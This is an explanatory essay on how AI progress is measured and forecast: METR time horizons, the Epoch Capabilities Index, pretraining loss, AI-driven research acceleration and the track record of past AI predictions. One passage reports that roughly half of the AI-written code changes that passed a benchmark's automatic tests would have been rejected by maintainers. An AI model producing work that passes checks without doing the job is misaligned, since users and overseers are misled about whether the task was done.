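METR gives AI agents a fixed set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do the same tasks as fast as they can. The version described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks. A task's length is usually the average time of the people who completed it. METR runs each agent several times on every task, then fits a curve for its chance of success, *P*, on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

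*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent takes, and that agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. It also explains that a "two-hour" task takes two hours for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, and that someone who knew the project would probably be quicker.

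From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon doubled about every 196 days. It doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Some of that acceleration depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, compared with 131 on the newer set.

By early 2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In June METR (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5,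 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its ability. Longer tasks are hard to make, and a METR researcher, replying to the critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, said that models seemed to have partly saturated one new set while its makers were still developing it.

The human timings are another weak point, because METR treats each one as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but this possible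 bias remains untested.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) argues that an error affecting every time horizon equally does little harm to a long-range forecast, even if the measurements are wrong by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at one doubling every seven months, the error shifts the forecast date by just under two years.

Unequal errors matter more. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 started at about 3.5 minutes, so some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was easier to achieve. But the horizon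 then rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in less than a year, so the easier range cannot explain all of the rapid growth. Even the low end of Opus 4.6's interval implies that the horizon doubled about every five months.

### One index from many benchmarks

Single benchmarks now saturate too fast to show a long trend, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, joined many of them into one scale, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles chess ratings, with tests as the opponents. If a model has capability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D*, its expected score is

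*S* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one fix the distance between the two, much as a player who has met both juniors and grandmasters does.

*The Epoch Brief* for 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points is a little over four months of progress. Scores also change as results come in, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166.

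In the index's formula with *a* = 1, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, one two units above scores 88%, and one three units above scores 95%. The index treats these steps as equal gains in ability because of the formula it uses. A different curve could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The order of the models would probably stay the same, but a claim that progress doubled in speed depends on the spacing.

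The choice of tests can also affect how fast AI appears to improve. Starting in 2024, benchmark makers produced many hard tests of mathematics, coding and long reasoning, just as developers began training models for those skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* checked four measures and found an acceleration around that time on three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions. So the acceleration was probably real for the kinds of work developers were targeting, but there is less evidence that it was general.

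### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of this value over all the tokens in the test.

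In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures and argued that developers should use loss as a common measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

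In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's researchers fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

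The factor of seven is due in large part to how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line reflects a backlog of research being applied, and extending it assumes that there is more backlog to apply. There are only months of data since the break, which is not yet enough to settle the matter.

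Mowshowitz also reports a concern that a change in tokens may distort the comparison. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the loss of its later models looks too high, and progress before 2026 looks too slow. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the whole shape of the trend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, though OpenAI admits that the test text is small.

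Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. The loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat from 2023 to late 2025, but in that time they learned to reason at length and improved enormously. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of this kind of progress is not reflected in loss. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, ECI scores at the same loss still rose over time, at 52% of the rate of the best such models (interval 35 to 75%). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, takes a similar view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), calling loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

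The ECI and METR's own index did not show the break in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. A forecaster who followed only the loss would have concluded in November that AI progress had sped up sevenfold, while one who followed only the ECI would have seen little change in the slope.

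### How the scale changes the forecast

The same results can lead to different projections, depending on how progress is measured. The table uses METR's time horizons for six models to show each model's gain over the one above it, first in minutes and then in doublings.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | – | – |
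| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 57 | 4.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 61 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 93 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 106 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 720 | 400 | 1.2 |

Measured in minutes, Opus 4.6 added more than all earlier progress in computing, but measured in doublings, it added about 15% of the progress since GPT-4. Progress curves sharply upwards when plotted in minutes and is close to a straight line, like the ECI, when plotted in doublings.

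METR's original tasks took humans between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). That range spans about 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling of a model's time horizon would mean solving about six percentage points more of them. A model series that gained six points every seven months would then be improving linearly by test score and exponentially by time horizon.

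This matters most when someone extrapolates the trend. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, the doubling time since 2019 gives a horizon of about 160 hours in February 2028, compared with 575 hours using the doubling time since 2023 and 3,600 hours using the one since 2024. In full-time work, that ranges from a month to nearly two years. At its recent rate, the ECI would rise from 174 to about 202 in two years. That forecast sounds much more modest, but nobody knows what a system scoring 202 could do.

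OpenAI's figures on its own research show the same effect. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in March its agents completed 23% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that in October they completed 46%. If the trend continues for another seven months, the projected figure is 69% if the rate gains another 23 points, 92% if it doubles again, and 71% if the odds of success grow by the same factor as before. Two measurements cannot show which rule is right, although another doubling after that would give an impossible figure above 100%.

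### Why steady progress can look like a jump

The arithmetic behind the Tower of Hanoi collapse applies to any task in which a single wrong step means failure. On a 20-step task, an agent that is 95% reliable on each step succeeds 36% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable succeeds 82% of the time. The next table shows an invented agent whose error rate halves every year.

| Year | Success on each step | Success on all 20 steps |
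|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 2 | 90% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 36% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 78% |

Someone who recorded only finished tasks would see almost no progress in the first year, even though half of the agent's total per-step improvement happened then. Between years one and four, they would see it go from useless to fairly dependable. Scoring each step separately would have given an early warning of this improvement.

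This simple model of independent errors also suggests why time horizons might grow exponentially. When the error rate per step is small, the number of steps that an agent can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by that rate, so halving the rate roughly doubles the length of task that the agent can manage. At a 5% error rate the number is about 14 steps, and at 1% it is about 69.

Real agents do not follow the model closely, however. They can notice and repair mistakes, which the model leaves out. If every step carried the same risk, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would also be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, which would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. METR's breakdown of GPT-5's results suggests why the gap is so wide. On tasks that take people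 between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate often means that an agent can do half the tasks and that retrying would not help much with the other half.

### What an average leaves out

No forecaster could have predicted from GPT-5's time horizon which third of those tasks it would always fail. A model's overall ECI score doesn't show where it is strong or weak either. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Claude Fable 5.1, which had a lower overall score. Loss is an even weaker guide to particular abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

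In OpenAI's research tasks, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If those were the only two kinds of task and equally common, the average would be 52%. That average could rise to 62% either because success at monitoring rose to 99% or because success at writing serving code rose to 45%. A manager hiring for the serving team would need to know which change had occurred.

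AI weaknesses are more likely to be removed early on tasks that a program can check than on tasks that call for judgement. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how its benefits shrink elsewhere. The update it summarises, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

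Even in checkable work, an AI can pass a test without doing the job adequately. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

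In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) sharply criticizes the projections. Naam used ECI scores to extend METR's trend to recent models and compared the results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

METR had already said that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that it expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. By Kwa's argument, a constant factor of 33 would only delay the forecast by five doublings, or a little under two years at the rate since 2023. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did, so the gap was widening rather than constant. The company data may understate progress, because people hand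 over harder work as they come to trust an agent, which would hold its success rate down even as it improved. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping their tasks fixed, but they resemble real work less.

### What keeps the trends going

A projection assumes that the causes of a past trend will continue. Chips are the easiest cause to count. Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the slower rate, the computing power sold per year would grow about 16-fold over three years, compared with 216-fold at the 2023 rate.

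Capabilities, as measured by the ECI, began to rise faster in 2024, just as growth in chip sales was slowing, so one trend can't be inferred from the other. Chips still limit what developers can train and how many experiments they can run. Even at the slower growth rate, yearly sales would rise nearly a hundredfold in five years. Unless chips provide computing far more cheaply, buyers would have to keep increasing their spending, so extending the trend partly means predicting how much investors will fund.

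Spending could also distort the trends if models solved longer tasks only at much greater expense. The cost of a successful run would then double faster than the time horizon. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that higher spending is not the main source of recent gains.

Training data is another constraint. LeCun estimates that large models are already trained on nearly all the public text on the internet, so developers have turned to problems whose answers a program can check. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that time horizons grew faster because reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with pretraining in scale. This catch-up can happen only once, and on that account it would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

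The largest uncertainty is how much AI itself speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

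Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what doubling the pace of capability progress would require. Capabilities depend on both computing power and methods, so if computing grows no faster, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. In her simple formula, research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by computing. With the same amount of computing, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that about ten times the labour is needed. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

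METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a smaller but more reliable estimate, based on an experiment. People were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and asked to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covers a single task whose result can be timed, and it compares two models, so it does not show how much either helps compared with having no AI.

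The acceleration may also have a less dramatic cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread begun in 2024, breaks the ECI down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when its agents were too weak to do much research, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, as one would expect if Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If AI is speeding up its own development, which is METR's explanation, the rate of progress may keep rising, but a late adoption of reinforcement learning would leave the rate higher and constant.

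A shortage of computing power could interrupt the first of those futures. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing for experiments would prevent any speed-up. A shortage could still arise later, because ten times as much research labour produces many more ideas to test, while the supply of chips needed to test them is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

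## How forecasts of AI have scored

Since the 1950s, people have publicly predicted whether trends in AI would continue, and many of the dates they named have now passed. Some forecasters expected far too much progress, and others far too little.

### Promises that came too early

Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected the problem of creating AI to be "substantially solved" within a generation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online collection, quotes both men, along with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010. The collection includes only forecasts that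 have failed or are still open, so it can't show how often AI forecasts fail.

Anyone could measure progress toward Simon's chess forecast by playing against the programs, as a ten-year-old did in 1960. There was no similar test for his forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, so a reader in 1975 couldn't have said whether machines were halfway there or only a small part of the way.

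In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hinton now admits the job predictions were wrong. Hinton had combined a forecast about reading images with one about a profession. Radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses, so a program could match them at reading scans without replacing them.

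*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) provides weak evidence for the same distinction. By September 2026, it had settled five well-known predictions and marked one as a hit, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were Hinton's prediction and three predictions about what would happen by the end of 2025, which were that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that AI agents would join the workforce. The site picks the most publicized predictions it can find, so its hit rate of one in five doesn't show how accurate forecasters are in general.

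### Driverless cars and Brooks's scorecard

Car and technology executives were just as wrong about automated driving. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty of their forecasts from around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of those came true.

That verdict depends on the executives having promised a car that needs no human help. At the end of 2025, Google's Waymo was carrying passengers in five American cities with nobody at the wheel, and an outside count in August 2025 had put its fleet at about 1,800 cars. But the cars contact remote staff for help with unclear situations, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. On 20 December, a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that replies came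 late, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

By July 2026 Waymo seemed likely to double its service to ten cities that year (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*), though it had cut back freeway driving in May after several safety incidents. Amazon's Zoox ran a much smaller service, and Tesla still had people riding in its taxis or following behind them. General Motors had closed its Cruise service in 2024. The executives were wrong about the date and didn't mention the remote staff, but a passenger in San Francisco could reasonably say that driverless taxis have arrived.

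Brooks also scores his own forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight with dates attached, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He now thinks he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 took him for a pessimist. For instance, he had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

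His most doubtful mark is for driverless taxis. He had predicted that no major American city would have a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had one in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He does not count his prediction as wrong, because people still step in remotely and Waymo's choice of stopping places is more limited than a human driver's.

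Brooks gave most of his dates as "no earlier than", so those predictions are correct even if the event never happens. A forecaster could score well for decades by writing "no earlier than 2100" beside a long list of inventions. Brooks made fewer predictions with deadlines, which are harder tests. He expected the next big thing in AI between 2023 and 2027, and language models took off in 2023, though he admits he didn't foresee that it would be language models. He also expected a major city to remove human drivers from a large area by 2031, but hardly any city has considered it.

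Brooks's forecasts have done best on robots in ordinary surroundings. In 2018 he said that before 2028 no robot would help old people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, and none would carry parcels from a van into a house. By July 2026 he had seen no solid demonstration of even one of those caring tasks. Brooks thinks research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming they all move at the same speed. But deployment can also be fast, and he did not foresee that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would go from 46 launches to 582 in eight years, growth of about 38% a year.

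### Forecasts that expected too little

For its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what AI went on to do.

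| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four events depended on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to say that each group made one large mistake than four separate ones. The superforecasters' mistake was larger. If the events had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have given the whole set a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

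Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

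The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel also underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own as a panel member. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Opinions on the panel varied widely. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030.

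Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% may be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The second correction helps less than it seems to. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, to about 41% over the next year, and to 94% in the nine months after that. The odds of solving a problem rose about 15-fold almost at once, doubled over the following year, and then rose 23-fold. Neither the scores nor the odds rose at a steady rate that a forecaster could have extrapolated.

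Forecasters did worst on research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of those problems by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, because he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and making new discoveries.

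Earlier surveys of AI researchers had done better. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would pass 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events up to 2023 and judged them "just right" overall. Yet Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, argued that most experts were surprised by language models in 2022 and 2023. The forecasts could be accurate overall and still miss these advances, because errors on different milestones can cancel out. For example, by 2023 AI could write a school essay, which was sooner than the researchers had forecast, but it still could not fold laundry, which they had expected by then.

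### A date worked out from brains and evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when AI would transform the economy. Cotra's "biological anchors" report first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then projected how much developers would be able to use each year. If training needs *R* operations, the largest training run so far used *E*₀, and the amount available grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is

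*T* = log(*R*/*E*₀)/log *g*.

Nobody knew *R*, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and gave each a weight. One was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. Another was the computation performed by the nervous systems of every animal in our evolutionary history, nearly all of them nematode worms. Others assumed a program about as powerful as a brain, and varied with whether the tasks it had to learn lasted seconds or years. Cotra also used Christiano's comparison of machines with living things to estimate how much less efficient AI was than the brain.

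The supply side used effective compute, which is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given ability, effective compute doubles with the same hardware. The median date was about 2052.

Scott Alexander revisited the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten. By then most AI forecasters expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Strictly, nobody can score the 2052 date yet, because the economic transformation has not happened. But several inputs can already be scored, and Alexander finds that Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 1.3 times a year and Epoch AI later estimated at 3 times.

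Alexander says that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it grew 10.7-fold. The gap between these rates is only threefold after one year, but more than 200-fold after five, when effective compute would have grown 605-fold at the lower rate and about 140,000-fold at the higher one. Algorithmic progress alone accounts for a 65-fold gap, since the expected 1.3-fold annual improvement compounds to 3.7-fold over five years and the observed 3-fold improvement compounds to 243-fold.

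The figure of 3.6 is probably too high for the old forecasts, because Alexander gives the same figure for the actual growth in physical compute alone. *Takeoff speeds update*, which seems to be the recalculation he relies on, starts from Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a successor to Cotra's. The update puts growth at about 2.5-fold a year in that model and about 12-fold in reality. The table applies all four rates to a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance Alexander describes.

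| Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over five years | Years to cross the gap | Arrival, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 98-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 605-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 140,000-fold | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | 249,000-fold | 11 | 2031 |

This is only a rough check, because the real models let growth change over time, but 2.5 comes much closer to Cotra's date than 3.6 does. The table also shows why the choice of anchor mattered less than critics expected. At 12-fold growth, a tenfold error in *R* moves the date by about a year.

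Faster growth explains only part of the error. In *Takeoff speeds update*, correcting the growth rates moves full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. A second change brings the central estimate to 2028 by cutting *R*, the computation required, by nearly four orders of magnitude. That change rests on a guess that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Alexander is right that algorithmic progress was the worst of the supply estimates, but the estimate of *R* also needed a large correction.

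### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress had received the least research of the report's four main components. The main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered that rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like that one but not at a system nobody had built. Later research suggested raising it instead, because old, easy tasks have less room for improvement and measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard ones.

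The figure of 3 is also disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that, apart from the invention of the transformer, better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. That is about 30% a year, which matches Cotra's number. A transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the size of the model. If developers switched to transformers once and then only built bigger models, the usual method would still show progress every year, even though the algorithm had stayed the same.

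Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay roughly divides this reduction into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the program to its chips, and 8 from better training text. Without the hardware, the factors multiply to 100, an improvement of about 1.9 times a year.

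*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes training after the text-prediction stage. These numbers are too high for a calculation like Cotra's, because developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, which doesn't help anyone trying to build the strongest model. Cotra's calculation needs the fall in compute from every cause except hardware, including better training text, so 1.3 is probably too low for it, but nobody has a precise replacement. Over ten years, a factor of 1.3 a year compounds to 14, and a factor of 3 compounds to 59,000.

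### Whether anchors can work at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that forecasts of this kind never work. In his view, the computation a brain performs is very weak evidence of what a quite different machine needs. He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first, and no calculation based on existing methods could account for those. Moravec had also based his date of 2010 on an estimate of the brain's computing power.

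Alexander replies that progress has mostly been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed, and that the new method Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. He counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a kink in the trend rather than a new paradigm. He also says the strangest anchors hardly mattered, since the highest and lowest cancelled out and left the sensible one in the middle. But he grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

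One critic of this partial defence compared it to defending an economist who had included both the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens in a growth forecast, on the grounds that the two cancel out. If a method produces absurd estimates at both ends, there is less reason to trust the one in the middle. The critic also thought that reasoning models were the sort of change Yudkowsky had predicted, because they improved AI without the usual increase in training. Another reader answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it does little to change the long-run trend.

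Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a more specific objection from David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had put the algorithms of 2020 about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argued that those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they couldn't measure the state of AI in 2020. Comparing chips with brains does give different answers over time, but it measures hardware rather than algorithms.

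Moravec's and Cotra's forecasts are the best evidence on the general question. Both started from the human brain, but Moravec's date was too early and Cotra's looks too late. So the method doesn't consistently err in one direction, but its errors are large and its users underestimated them. By 2026, most forecasters expected dates so early that Cotra had given them less than a 10% chance. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out one cause, that Cotra's model used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates. Yudkowsky got the direction of Cotra's error right, but any date well before 2050 would have done that. Cotra's calculation had the advantage that others could find the wrong number and replace it.

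### What people tend to get wrong, and when

The best way to compare kinds of forecast is to look at several predictions made by the same people at the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the year's results with the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed at the end of 2024.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
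| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted test scores much more accurately than the tournament's forecasters had. They were an unusual group, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But those who expected this to happen later predicted the scores about as accurately.

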